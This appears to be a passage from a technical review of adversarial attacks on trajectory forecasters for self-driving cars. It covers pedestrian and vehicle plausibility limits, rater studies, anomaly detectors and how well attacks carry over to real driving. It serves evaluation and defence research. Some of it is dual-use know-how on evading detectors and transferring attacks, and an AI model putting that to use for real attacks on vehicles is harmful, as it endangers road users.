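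All of the false-negative results in the 2025 study come from one forecaster and one simulated junction, and the study's two versions describe the cars there differently. The paper describes 1,024 left turns, while the thesis reports the same results but counts only 53 turning cars and 973 stationary ones. If the thesis is right, the turning cars could account for at most 5 of the 72 percentage points. A car accelerating from rest at the permitted 2 m/s² covers only about 1.5 m in 1.2 seconds, so most of the collisions would involve cars that had been waiting almost in the victim car's path. Such collisions are a real danger at junctions, but a much narrower one than "over 70% of attacks cause a collision" suggests.

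The 2026 journal version by Schumann and co-authors widens the tests to cover two forecasters and several datasets, and again reports significant increases in errors and collision rates. In their 2026 study of defences, Schumann and colleagues used the consistent attack to raise the ADE but did not repeat the collision test. At the simulated junction, the attack, with displacements limited to 0.25 m, raised the ADE of Trajectron++ from 0.47 to 0.66 m and that of ADAPT from 1.17 to 1.87 m. On the roundabouts described earlier, it affected Trajectron++ far more than ADAPT, so results from one location do not establish which forecaster is more robust. *STEP*, by Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025), is a platform for wider comparisons, with 12 datasets, nine trajectory forecasters, and built-in attacks on positions and control inputs.

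### When the attacker may change manoeuvre

A real attacker has no reason to complete the recorded manoeuvre. They can prepare for a left turn and then go straight, or do the opposite, whichever is more harmful. A security analysis that keeps the car within 0.9 m of its original path will miss most such attacks. The analysis should still require the altered past and future to form one drivable trajectory, and it should score the forecast against the altered future.

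In Zhang and colleagues' fake lane change, the attacker's car has to stay in its lane while the forecast shows it moving into the victim car's lane. If the altered history left the attacker's car drifting so fast that it actually entered that lane, braking would be the correct response. The evaluator therefore has to find a drivable future in which the attacker's car stays in its lane, but this future doesn't have to match the recorded positions or speeds.

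However, displacement errors are hard to interpret when the attacker can choose any future. Within three seconds, a car travelling at 10 m/s could brake at 8 m/s² and stop after 6 m, or accelerate at 3 m/s² and cover 43.5 m. These end points are 37 m apart, so any single forecast misses at least one of them by more than 18 m. An attacker who chooses the future after seeing the forecast can therefore produce a large FDE for any forecaster without altering the history. A fairer measure is how much the error grows when the same future follows the altered history instead of the original one. Another option is to count collisions or needless braking by a victim car that reacts.

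The attacker's car must stay close to its recorded manoeuvre when the evaluator scores predictions against the recorded future, as most published comparisons do. This also matters in simulations that replay the other road users' recorded motion. If the car originally turned left but now goes straight on, a cyclist who waited for the turn will still wait in the replay, and a driver who braked for it will still brake even though the car is no longer there.

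## Setting limits for pedestrians

Several of the vehicle limits discussed so far fail for pedestrians, who can sidestep and turn on the spot. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.3 m/s, a pedestrian covers 0.52 m between positions recorded every 0.4 seconds, the interval in the pedestrian datasets used in *TrajRS*. The usual vehicle curvature limit of 0.2 per metre would allow a change of direction of only 6° over that distance. A right-angle turn within one interval has a curvature of 3 per metre, fifteen times the limit.

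Acceleration is a better quantity to limit because a single limit on the acceleration vector covers slowing down, sidestepping and turning. The right-angle turn changes the walker's velocity by 1.8 m/s, which requires an acceleration of 4.6 m/s² over 0.4 seconds. Under a limit of 3 m/s², this walker could turn by up to 55° per sample, and anyone moving at 0.6 m/s or less could reverse direction completely. The permitted turn shrinks as speed rises, as it does for a car limited by tyre grip.

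### How fast people stop and sidestep

Experiments on sudden stops give a rough idea of where to set the limit. In *Biomechanical Analysis of Unplanned Gait Termination According to a Stop-Signal Task Performance*, Koo and Kwon (2023) had 20 young adults walk at their own pace. A sound played as one foot landed, and they had to stop with the next footfall. The analysis left out trials with an extra step, so it shows that people can stop within a step but not how often they manage it. *Association of Arch Stiffness with Plantar Impulse Distribution* (2020) describes a similar task in which walkers had to stop on the next section, about 50 cm long, of a pressure plate.

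In *Gait initiation and termination strategies in patients with Prader-Willi syndrome* (2017), the healthy group took a median of 1.12 seconds to stop. Assuming a walking speed of 1.3 m/s, that is an average deceleration of 1.2 m/s². Stopping within 0.5 m from the same speed requires an average of 1.7 m/s², or 3.5 m/s² if the walker needs 0.2 seconds to react and covers 0.26 m in that time. A limit of 3 to 4 m/s² therefore seems reasonable for a healthy adult walking, but it depends on the assumed speed, and none of these experiments included turning. The limit on speed has to be well above walking pace, or the test will exclude a child running into the road.

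People also move sideways in a way that a vehicle model cannot reproduce. In *A novel robot for imposing perturbations during overground walking* (2016), a robot pushed walkers to the left. They first placed the right foot almost directly in front of the left, then the left foot further left, and then the right foot far to the right, which brought them back to their original line.

### What S-ATTack's 20 cm limit permits

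*Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?* (Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues, 2021) introduced S-ATTack, an early attack on pedestrian forecasters that limits only how far it moves the observed positions. The attack is designed to alter one person's observed path until the forecaster predicts that this person will come within 0.2 m of someone else. The score depends only on predicted positions, so it avoids comparing the forecast with a recorded future that the person could not reach from the altered path.

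The attack may move each observed position by at most 0.2 m. Its objective also favours small perturbations, and it stops at the first predicted collision, but nothing limits speed, acceleration or smoothness. The definition limits the straight-line length of each shift to 0.2 m, but the printed algorithm caps the two coordinates separately, which allows a diagonal shift of 0.28 m. It also caps only positive shifts, so anyone who reimplements it has to add the lower bound.

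To see what such a cap permits, take the same walker and move one recorded position forward by 0.1 m. The computed speeds become 1.3, 1.55, 1.05 and 1.3 m/s, and the acceleration at the moved position changes by

2 × 0.1 / 0.4² = 1.25 m/s²

This is close to the average deceleration of a healthy adult coming to a complete stop. It would look odd in the middle of a steady walk, but a person could do it. Larger caps, and shifts that alternate between forwards and backwards, require more:

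| Largest shift along the path | Added acceleration, one position moved | Added acceleration, neighbours moved in opposite directions | Change in speed between those neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 m | 0.4 m/s² | 0.75 m/s² | 0.15 m/s |
| 0.1 m | 1.25 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 2.5 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 1 m/s |

Alternating shifts of 0.2 m make the walker's computed speed jump between 0.3 and 2.3 m/s from one sample to the next. People take roughly two steps a second, so the walker would have to switch between a near standstill and a run at almost every step.

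Saadatnejad and colleagues chose 0.2 m because the best localisation methods of the time had a larger average error per frame. If errors in successive frames were independent, an average error of 0.2 m would produce a standard deviation of about 2.4 m/s² in the computed acceleration along the path. Around 60% of the values for a person walking steadily would then exceed 1.25 m/s² in magnitude, and the 0.1 m shift would be hard to distinguish from the noise. In practice, errors in neighbouring frames tend to be similar and tracking software smooths the path, so the spread of accelerations in the unmodified histories is a better measure of the noise.

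A perturbation no larger than tracking noise can also cause far more predicted collisions than the noise does. For the forecaster D-Pool, random shifts averaging 0.2 m raised the share of scenes with a predicted collision from 7.3% to 17.6%. Saadatnejad and colleagues reached 88% with optimised shifts averaging only 0.042 m.

Across six forecasters tested in 2021, the attack raised the collision rate from 7–16% to 59–90%, with average shifts of 3 to 11 cm. Small averages can still hide implausible motion, since an average of 3 cm over nine positions allows a 20 cm shift in one of them. The attack tended to put its largest shifts near the end of the history, where the forecasters were most sensitive. Some of that sensitivity is justified, because moving the last position forward by 10 cm adds 0.25 m/s to the walker's latest speed, and a constant-velocity forecast would then end 1.3 m further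 ahead after twelve steps.

Two other results suggest that the attack does not depend on jerky motion. When the researchers smoothed each altered path with a fourth-degree polynomial before passing it to D-Pool, the collision rate fell from 88% to 61.6%, but it rose back to 72% when the attack accounted for the smoothing. In a separate experiment on a different test set, with perturbations capped at 0.03 m, the attack still raised D-Pool's collision rate from 7.3% to 37.3%. A person could easily have walked those paths, since a 0.03 m cap can add at most 0.75 m/s² in either coordinate. The altered histories also did not make a collision inevitable, because a hand-written model with an explicit rule for avoiding others predicted collisions in at most 1.3% of cases when given perturbations made for the learned forecasters.

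### Attacks on body poses

Some forecasters predict whole-body movement from the three-dimensional positions of the joints. In *Physics-constrained Attack against Convolution-based Human Motion Prediction*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked four of them. They first removed the body's overall position and rotation from two of the three datasets, so on those datasets the attack could change how a leg swings but not move the person closer to the kerb.

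The attack maximises

forecast error − 0.5 · (L_temp + L_BL)

where L_temp penalises changes in the velocity and acceleration of each joint, and L_BL penalises changes in bone length. Neither quantity is fixed. The only hard limit is a cap on each joint coordinate, set as a fraction of the shortest side of a box around the body. At the lowest setting, 1%, it averages 3.3 mm in the dataset Human3.6M. (The paper gives the unit as metres, which would make the people in it over 300 m wide.)

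The bone-length penalty, as printed, subtracts the total length of the altered bones from that of the original bones. Longer bones therefore improve the attacker's score, and a stretched arm can cancel out a shortened leg. A reimplementation should instead add up the absolute change in each bone's length.

A cap of a few millimetres does not guarantee smooth motion, because these data have 25 frames a second. Moving a joint by 3.3 mm in one frame changes its computed acceleration by about 4 m/s². Duan and colleagues compared the attack with and without the two penalties on three forecasters, always with the 1% cap. The errors are average distances between predicted and actual joint positions, one second ahead:

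| Forecaster | Error without attack (mm) | Error with cap only (mm) | Error with cap and penalties (mm) | Average change in joint acceleration, without and with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTD | 114.3 | 267.7 | 210.5 | 8.86 and 1.08 |
| TrajectoryCNN | 110.6 | 284.6 | 233.8 | 10.82 and 1.10 |
| HRI | 112.1 | 248.7 | 209.4 | 5.78 and 1.41 |

The penalties cut the change in acceleration by 76 to 90% but removed only 29 to 37% of the error that the attack had added, so most of the added error did not come from abrupt joint motion. The accelerations have no stated unit, but if they are in millimetres per frame squared, as their size suggests, the penalties reduced the change for LTD from about 5.5 to 0.7 m/s².

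The team measured naturalness by the average changes in bone length, velocity and acceleration. All three compare the altered motion with the original, so they measure how much it changed but not whether a person could have moved that way. The attack does not check balance, joint range or foot contact with the ground. Duan and colleagues found the altered poses hard to tell from the originals frame by frame, but the person appeared to shake when they animated the poses.

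As with S-ATTack, the end of the history mattered most. HRI receives 50 frames, and attacking only the last two added 82% as much error as attacking all 50. The team warns that under a looser cap, the last altered pose may no longer connect to the recorded future. Evaluators should therefore also check the acceleration across that join, as the search attack does.

### Limits based on gait and behaviour

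So far, few studies restrict attacks on pedestrian forecasters to ways people actually walk or behave. In *BadHMP* (2024), Xu, Wang and Chang could point to only a few studies of attacks on skeleton-based networks of any kind. Schumann and colleagues retested their vehicle limits in 2026, but only on cars at a junction and on roundabouts.

*TrajRS*, also from 2026, still describes pedestrian perturbations by distance alone. Zhang and colleagues limit the combined size of all the shifts in a person's history, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squares. S-ATTack limits each position separately, so the same number sets a different limit in each paper. Eight shifts of 0.2 m have a combined size of 0.57 m, but a combined limit of 0.57 m would also allow a single position to move that far, which adds 7 m/s² to the person's acceleration.

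The most explicit use of biomechanics comes from attacks on action recognition, where a network classifies the action of a moving skeleton. In *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that a motion can be close to a natural one and still be unnatural. They guide the perturbation with a generative model trained on real motion, and they measure how natural the result is without comparing it to the original. One measure averages the fourth derivative of each joint's position over time, and lower values count as more natural because muscles activate smoothly. The printed formula averages positive and negative values, which cancel, so an evaluator should take the magnitude first. The paper also checks whether the feet slide along the ground and whether bones change length.

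On clean motion-capture data, their attack averaged 16 on this measure, compared with 111 to 276 for four older attacks. On NTU60, a lower-quality dataset, all five attacks scored between 396 and 413. Noise in the recordings can apparently hide the difference the measure is meant to detect. The measure would also be of little use for ordinary pedestrian histories, because a fourth derivative needs five successive positions, which span 1.6 seconds and about three steps.

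*Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (Wang, Dogar and colleagues, 2026) limits pedestrians' behaviour instead of their body motion. It simulates pedestrians with COMMOTIONS, a model of how people perceive an approaching car, decide whether to cross and start walking. For each of 100 simulated individuals, the search looks for the moment of the car's approach that leaves the smallest time gap between person and car at the crossing point. It cannot move the pedestrians directly. For eight of them, the gap fell below 1.5 seconds, the threshold for a dangerous encounter.

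The study tests a car's controller, not a forecaster, but it shows a drawback of tuning on unrealistic pedestrians. Wang and colleagues tuned the car's braking distance once on the dangerous human-like crossings and once on a rule-based jaywalker who dashes, freezes and retreats, then tested both versions on the same human-like pedestrians. The car tuned on the jaywalker braked sharply in 38% of encounters, against 17% for the other, and lost five times as much time. Its smallest time gap was 1.62 seconds, no better than the other car's 1.80.

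In *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) train a model of evasive behaviour on recorded dangerous encounters and use it to simulate more than 198,000 new ones. An attack on a forecaster could search within either kind of model, much as AdvDO searches within a vehicle model, but it would find only failures that the model's pedestrians can cause. COMMOTIONS leaves out groups and eye contact, and Wang and colleagues tested it with one pedestrian and one car at a single zebra crossing.

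## Testing whether the motion looks normal to people and detectors

A car travelling at 10 m/s can weave 30 cm to either side of a straight path, completing a full cycle every two seconds, without leaving its lane. Its sideways acceleration peaks at just under 3 m/s² and its curvature at 0.03 per metre, both well within what an ordinary car's tyres and steering allow. The motion is dynamically feasible, but a driver behind would probably suspect drunk driving.

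Zhang and colleagues wanted their altered trajectories to obey physics and look like normal driving. They argued that the 1 m cap preserves the original behaviour, and that a small share of normal trajectories change acceleration as often as the altered ones. But the weaving car also stays within that cap, and the researchers did not ask anyone to judge the trajectories.

### AdvDO's human study

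Cao and colleagues drew 50 of their altered trajectories on maps that showed lanes, roads and crosswalks, and showed them to five people with driving licences. On average, a rater judged 2.2 of the 50 (4.4%) to break traffic rules. The reported spread is ±1.3 trajectories (±2.6 percentage points), presumably the standard deviation across raters.

This is weak evidence that the motion looks normal. The question was about rules, and the weaving car stays in its lane and breaks no rule that a map would reveal. In addition, a still drawing shows where a car went but not how fast, so a car that keeps braking and accelerating looks the same as one driving at a steady speed. This matters because the 2025 experiments suggested that attacks on control inputs can work mainly by changing speed.

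With so few raters, the average also doesn't show how many trajectories looked wrong. The five raters made 11 adverse judgements in total. These could concern as few as three trajectories, if the raters agreed with one another, or as many as 11, which is 22% of the sample.

Cao and colleagues don't mention showing raters unaltered trajectories as a control, or trajectories from the search attack, so there is nothing to compare the 4.4% with. The raters might have objected to none of the unaltered trajectories, but they might also have objected to about 4%, because real drivers cut corners and tracking errors can push a recorded car across a line. In that case, the attack would not have increased the share of trajectories that raters objected to.

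### Asking people to pick the altered trajectory

A stronger test would show each rater two animations of the same scene, one with the recorded trajectory and one with the altered trajectory, and ask which is altered. Raters who only guess will be right 50% of the time. If they notice a share q of the alterations and guess on the rest, they will be right in 50% + q/2 of cases, so a score of 60% means they notice one alteration in five.

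The number of judgements needed to tell 60% from chance, with 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, is

n = [(1.96 · √(0.5 · 0.5) + 0.84 · √(0.6 · 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

Distinguishing 55% accuracy from chance takes about 780 judgements. The formula assumes independent judgements, but a more perceptive rater will be right more often than others across all scenes. The evaluator can correct for this by multiplying n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per rater and ρ is the correlation between them. With 40 judgements per rater and a correlation of 0.05, a requirement of about 194 judgements rises to about 570, or 15 raters.

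A score near 50% does not prove that nobody can see the difference. With 194 independent judgements, the 95% confidence interval extends about 7 percentage points either way, so even a score of exactly 50% would be compatible with raters who notice one alteration in seven.

The two versions must also differ only in the perturbation. Recorded positions contain tracking noise, while positions from a vehicle model are smooth, so raters could pick the right answer by smoothness alone. A path much smoother than those of the surrounding cars would be a clue, even though Yin and colleagues treat smoothness as part of stealth. Passing the recorded trajectory through the same vehicle model, without a perturbation, removes the difference. Including a few crude alterations, such as a car that brakes at several times the acceleration of gravity, would show whether the raters are paying attention. A nuScenes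 history lasts only 1.5 seconds, so raters also need to see some of the motion before and after it.

### Human studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent human studies do use moving scenes, but their participants rate generated traffic, not altered histories. Pu and colleagues included the control that AdvDO's study lacks. They took four dangerous encounters between a car and a pedestrian and made three videos of each: one with recorded trajectories, one with their own behaviour model, and one with the CARLA simulator's default controller. Fifty-one people with a background in transport engineering or a related field watched the 12 videos in random order and rated their realism on a five-point scale. Pu and colleagues excluded seven raters whose scores suggested inattention or bias, and concluded that people could not distinguish their model's behaviour from the recorded behaviour.

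They report an agreement of 0.763 among the remaining 44 raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but that is the reliability of an average over all 44. The same data imply a reliability of about 0.07 for a single rater and 0.27 for a panel of five. AdvDO's raters answered a different question, so the five-person figure doesn't carry over directly, but it suggests that five people are too few for judgements of this kind.

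In *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), 30 licensed drivers rated 40 videos and found the scenes realistic and dangerous. In *From Particles to Perils* (2026), every video had a median realism rating above 3, the neutral point of the scale. One dissenting rater complained that the cars "were constantly changing lanes". Ratings alone don't identify the pattern that looks wrong, so such comments are worth collecting. A rating above neutral also doesn't show whether recorded traffic would have scored higher.

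### Similarity and sensitivity measures

Human tests take time, so most papers use calculated measures instead. Cao and colleagues compared altered and original paths with five measures of similarity. One is the Fréchet distance, often explained as the shortest lead that would let a person walk along one path and a dog along the other, with neither turning back. Another is the area between the two paths. They also measured how much the attack changes the car's influence on other road users. On all three, AdvDO's two variants, which fix the car's state at the start of the history (Opt-init) or at the present moment (Opt-end), changed less than the search attack did:

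| Measure | Search attack | Opt-init | Opt-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | 0.249 | 0.143 | 0.056 |
| Area between the paths | 0.889 | 0.593 | 0.305 |
| Change in sensitivity | 2.33 | 1.34 | 1.12 |

The first two rows measure closeness to the original path, so a car can score well on them while moving implausibly. The weaving car has a Fréchet distance of 0.3 m, while a car that drives smoothly 0.5 m to the left of its original line has a distance of 0.5 m. Over 20 m of road, the areas are about 3.8 m² and 10 m². The weaving car therefore scores better on both measures, even though its motion looks less normal. A car that keeps braking and accelerating along its original line scores zero on both, because neither accounts for timing.

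The sensitivity measure comes from work on planning. It estimates how strongly one road user's trajectory affects the plan of another. Cao and colleagues averaged it over the road users near the attacker's car and subtracted the value for the original trajectory:

S(X) = (1/m) · Σ PI(X, Xᵢ), summed over the m road users within 5 m  
change in sensitivity = S(X_altered) − S(X_original)

Here PI is the effect of trajectory X on road user i. This captures something that similarity measures miss, since half a metre matters more beside another car than on an empty road. But it measures how the motion affects others, not how it looks. Gentle, ordinary braking can change a neighbour's plan a lot, while weaving along an empty road affects nobody. The 5 m radius also excludes a car following 10 m behind, which sudden braking would affect most. Without values for ordinary variation between drivers,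 nobody can tell whether a change of 1.12 is small.

Cao and colleagues also argue indirectly that their trajectories are realistic. They used the same method to push recorded trajectories in random directions, then added the results to AgentFormer's training data. Its ADE on normal histories fell from 1.83 to 1.69 m. But extra variety in the training data can improve a forecaster even when some of it is odd, and these trajectories were generated using a different objective from the attack's.

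### Comparing statistics with real traffic

Another approach compares the altered trajectories as a group with recorded driving. *SaFeR* (2026), a method for generating dangerous traffic scenes, compares speed and acceleration using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. *RCG* (2025) compares acceleration and yaw (the direction a vehicle faces) using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values in one distribution would have to move to match the other. *RCG* calls its distances only a "rough proxy" for realistic behaviour.

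Such comparisons ignore the order of the values. A car that speeds up at 1 m/s² for two seconds and then brakes at 1 m/s² for two seconds has the same distribution of accelerations as one that switches between the two every tenth of a second. Also comparing jerk would reveal the difference.

The result also depends on which traffic the motion is compared with. *RCG* does not penalise vehicles for leaving the road, because vehicles often do so in real crashes. That is reasonable for generating crashes, but an attacker who wants to go unnoticed has to resemble ordinary traffic.

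A learned model can assess the order of events and the road layout together. The discriminator in the 2024 generative attack by Fan and colleagues does this, but a high score from it is poor evidence that the attack looks normal, because the generator was trained to raise that score. An evaluator would need to train a new classifier on altered and recorded histories, then test it on scenes that neither model was trained on. Learning from real traffic does not guarantee plausible motion. Cao and colleagues show a scene from STRIVE, a generator with a learned traffic model, in which a car drives in the oncoming lane to hit the self-driving car.

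### Anomaly detectors

Anomaly detectors test plausibility more directly. Zhang and colleagues built a simple one that raises an alarm if the variance of acceleration over a trajectory exceeds a threshold. On three-second trajectories from Apolloscape, it caught 88% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 27% of normal trajectories. It outperformed a support vector machine (SVM, a standard classifier) that used the size and direction of the acceleration.

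The rule catches jerky attacks but not steady ones. In an earlier example, an extra 0.89 m/s² throughout the history put a cruising car 1 m ahead of its recorded position. Constant acceleration has no variance, so this perturbation would pass. An attacker who knows the rule can also penalize the variance in the objective.

Jiao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Representation for Anomaly Detection of Vehicle Trajectories*, tested learned detectors on histories from Argoverse 1 and 2. They used two kinds of attack: one that maximises the overall forecast error, and one that pushes the forecast sideways. One of their three measures, the ROC AUC, is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen altered history a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. It therefore works like the score in the test with pairs, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection:

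| Detector | Training data | Overall-error attack | Sideways attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on acceleration | Normal and altered histories | 0.59 to 0.63 | 0.64 to 0.75 |
| Contrastive network | Normal and altered histories | 0.93 to 0.94 | 0.98 |
| One-class SVM on trajectories | Normal histories only | 0.55 to 0.58 | 0.54 to 0.64 |
| Reconstruction network | Normal histories only | 0.77 to 0.81 | 0.79 to 0.83 |

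The contrastive network learns to place normal scenes close together in an abstract space and altered ones further away. The reconstruction network compresses a history into a few numbers, some of which represent the driver's intention and aggressiveness, and flags the history if it cannot reconstruct it accurately. Both networks use features that combine the trajectory with the map and the surrounding traffic.

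The same attacks can thus score as almost normal on one detector and clearly abnormal on another. Jiao and colleagues write that the altered and original histories "look very close to human eyes", though they did not test this on people. If they are right, a learned detector may still flag attacks that people would accept as normal.

The best scores probably overstate how well such a detector would do on the road. Jiao and colleagues counted a history as anomalous only if the attack succeeded, with an ADE above 5 m or a sideways error above 1.5 m. The altered histories may therefore come disproportionately from difficult scenes, which a detector with a map could learn to recognise. The detector also works best when trained on the attack it must detect. On Argoverse 1, the contrastive network's score fell from 0.93 to 0.89 when it was trained on sideways attacks and tested on the other kind.

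Some newer detectors monitor forecast errors instead of the motion itself. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, add up evidence from successive errors and adjust the alarm threshold to how difficult the current traffic is to predict. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models* (2026) also treats large forecast errors as a sign of abnormal driving. Such detectors may be useful in a self-driving car, but they cannot test whether the motion is plausible. Attacks are designed to increase forecast error, so a successful attack tends to trigger the alarm however ordinary the motion looks.

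### Why most alarms would be false

Attacks are presumably very rare in traffic, so even a modest false-alarm rate is a serious problem. If one trajectory in 10,000 were an attack, Zhang and colleagues' variance rule would catch it 88% of the time but raise about 2,700 false alarms among the other 9,999, or roughly 3,070 for every attack caught. For half of the alarms to be real at the same catch rate, the detector could raise a false alarm on only one normal trajectory in about 11,400.

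A self-driving car that checks 20 nearby vehicles every three seconds would get about 6,500 false alarms an hour from the variance rule, too many to brake at each one. Zhang and colleagues instead smoothed the trajectories that triggered an alarm, which reduced the forecast error under attack by 12% but raised it on normal trajectories by 6%. Smoothing every trajectory reduced the error under attack by 13% but raised the normal error by 28%.

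Guo and Su's results show the same problem with a much better detector. On histories altered with Zhang and colleagues' method, the detector reached a ROC AUC of 0.93 for the forecaster GRIP++ and 0.95 for FQA. But its precision, the share of alarms that are real, averaged over the possible thresholds, was 0.11 for GRIP++ (about one alarm in nine) and 0.20 for FQA (one in five).

An evaluator who only wants to know whether altered histories look normal can ignore the base rate, because they already know which histories are altered. They can instead compare the two alarm rates, which for the variance rule are 88% on altered trajectories and 27% on normal ones. If an attack lowered the first rate to 27%, this rule could no longer distinguish the attack's trajectories from ordinary driving. The evaluator can also discard every altered history that triggers the alarm and report the forecast error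 on the rest. For Zhang and colleagues' attack, about 12% of the altered histories would remain.

*Safe Driving Adversarial Trajectory Can Mislead* reports that trajectories from earlier attacks deviate so much from human driving that anomaly detectors can easily identify them as hazardous, and that its own trajectories are much stealthier. The first finding fits the results for the contrastive network but not those for the SVM on acceleration, which barely beat guessing on one of the attacks. Whether an attack counts as stealthy therefore depends on the detector. A useful comparison would run several detectors on both old and new attacks, set each detector to the same false-alarm rate on recorded histories, and report the share of each attack's trajectories that each detector catches.

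## Checking whether an attacker's car could drive the trajectory

An altered path can satisfy every limit described so far and still be useless to an attacker, who has to drive it on a road next to a victim car that behaves as expected. In the procedure that Zhang and colleagues describe, the attacker drives near the victim car, chooses a period in the near future and predicts how the surrounding traffic will move during it. The attacker then computes an altered path and drives it. This assumes that:

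- the attacker knows the forecaster's parameters, or can at least submit histories and see the forecasts
- the attacker can predict the surrounding traffic well enough
- the attacker's car follows the computed path exactly
- the victim car observes the path as planned and is where the attacker expected it to be.

These assumptions matter for a security analysis but not for a worst-case evaluation.

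### Access to the forecaster

Black-box attacks require less knowledge of the forecaster than white-box attacks but many more trials. Zhang and colleagues' particle swarm tests ten candidates in each of up to 100 rounds, or about 1,000 forecasts in total. The earlier example from Li and colleagues took 2,007 queries. On the road, each query would require another drive past the victim car, so the attacker realistically needs a private copy of the forecaster.

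An attacker without a copy of the target forecaster can prepare the attack on a different one and hope that it carries over. Zhang and colleagues' transferred attacks usually raised the error, but the errors were much smaller than on the forecaster used to prepare the attack. They were 61 to 65% as large on FQA, 40 to 43% on GRIP++ and about 16% on Trajectron++. Some of that 16% is ordinary forecast error, since the same calculation gives 6 to 8% for Trajectron++'s errors on unmodified histories.

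Bai and colleagues' EL-Attack seems to transfer better. They trained it against VectorNet and apparently didn't retrain it to reach the 87.6% success rate against TNT reported earlier. Its success rate was 41.6% against Traj-LLM, a newer forecaster built on a large language model.

### Predicting the surrounding traffic

Most experiments give the attack the recorded movements of all other road users, which a real attacker could not know in advance. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters in 75 Apolloscape scenes. The simulated attacker knew the first three seconds of traffic, used GRIP++ to predict the next three, and computed the altered path from those predictions.

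The errors averaged 95% of those obtained with the recorded movements. The average displacement error (ADE), for example, was 6.82 m instead of 7.14 m. Only the forward deviation fell noticeably, from 4.80 m to 3.92 m. The small overall change fits the earlier finding that removing the other road users made no clear difference.

This assumption therefore seems harmless for GRIP++, although a forecaster that relies more on interactions between vehicles could respond differently. The experiment also measured only forecast error. On a road, another car might brake unexpectedly and block the attacker's path.

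### Misleading every forecast for three seconds

Because a new forecast soon replaces a bad one, Zhang and colleagues also looked for one path that would mislead every forecast for three seconds. On Apolloscape, that means six forecasts in a row. The results, averaged over three forecasters in 2022, were much weaker:

| | One forecast | Every forecast for three seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in ADE | 239% | 142% |
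| Increase in FDE | 206% | 127% |
| Average sideways deviation | 2.49 m | 0.95 m |
| Average deviation along the road | 6.31 m | 1.55 m |
| Deviations above half a lane width (1.85 m) | 53.6% | 22% |

The figure of 62.2% given earlier for single forecasts covers all three datasets, so 53.6% is the right one to compare with 22%.

The longer attack is harder because each altered position appears in several successive histories. A position that suggests a leftward drift when it is the latest becomes the second latest half a second later, so the next position has to be even further left to suggest the same drift. A car that appears to drift left at 1 m/s for three seconds has to move about 3 m, which is most of a lane change. The 1 m cap allows at most 2 m, from the right edge of the permitted band to the left edge.

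The deviations in a chosen direction fell more than the ADE, probably because ADE counts errors in every direction. Forecasts that are wrong to the left and then to the right still raise it, but an attacker who wants to fake a lane change needs all the errors to be in the same direction.

Even so, 22% may understate the danger. In the fake lane change described earlier, an average deviation of only 1.27 m triggered emergency braking. In another three-second case, the attacker's car drove about 10 m ahead of the victim car and varied its speed. The average error towards the rear rose from 0.22 to 2.99 m, and the planner slowed the victim car in response to predicted braking that never happened. Counting how often the planner changes its decision would be more informative than any fixed threshold in metres.

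The attacker also has to start driving the altered path before the attack takes full effect. Yu, Han and colleagues pointed out in *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving* (2025) that normal driving in the history dilutes the effect of the altered part. An Apolloscape history contains six positions half a second apart, so altering all of it takes 2.5 seconds of driving. Zhang and colleagues count only the forecasts made once the whole history is altered, so their three-second attack alters 11 positions and requires five seconds of precise driving.

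### Errors in driving and in observation

In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), Lou, Zhu and colleagues object that an attacker can hardly drive a precomputed path precisely. Yu and colleagues agree, and attribute the difficulty to limited coordinate precision and varying road conditions.

More realistic attacks need more precision. When Schumann and colleagues attacked the ADE and required a consistent future, positions in the history moved by only 5.4 cm on average, and the largest shift in each history averaged 15 cm. Attacks on the FDE moved positions by 16 cm on average.

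Small control errors can quickly add up to that much. Suppose the attacker's car is commanded to accelerate at 2 m/s² but delivers 5% more or less. The position error after t seconds is ½ · 0.1 · t², or 5 cm after one second and 45 cm after three. A car that measures its position and corrects its course can stop the error from growing. The satellite positioning in Lou and colleagues' test car was accurate to within centimetres, so measurement need not be the obstacle, but the car still responds to each correction with a delay.

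A constant delay on a straight road does little harm to an attack, because it shifts every position equally. Errors that change from one sample to the next do weaken it.

The simulated car in the attack by Yin and colleagues partly allows for such errors, but it executes its own steering commands perfectly.

In *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, Song, Ozmen and colleagues (2023) tested how often attacks still work when the attacker controls the car imperfectly. Their system, Acero, searches for manoeuvres that make simulated self-driving software crash or break a safety rule. It found 219 such manoeuvres against openpilot, a driver-assistance system, and 122 against Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. They sorted these into 28 groups, took one attack from each and replayed it ten times with random errors of up to 5% in the throttle, brake and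 steering commands. On average, about 25% of the replays succeeded against openpilot and 27% against Autoware.

Song and colleagues conclude that human drivers could still carry out such attacks. Only one attempt in four would succeed, but that might well be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. The replays repeated fixed commands without correcting the car's course, so a path-following controller would probably do better. Replays without added error would show how much of the failure rate comes from imprecise control.

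These results are also weak evidence about small perturbations. Of the 28 groups, 13 involved the attacker's car blocking the victim car's view, five exploited faults in the planner, and ten involved perception errors, which in this study include wrong path predictions. A manoeuvre that hides an obstacle behind a car probably tolerates more error than one that depends on a difference of 5 cm.

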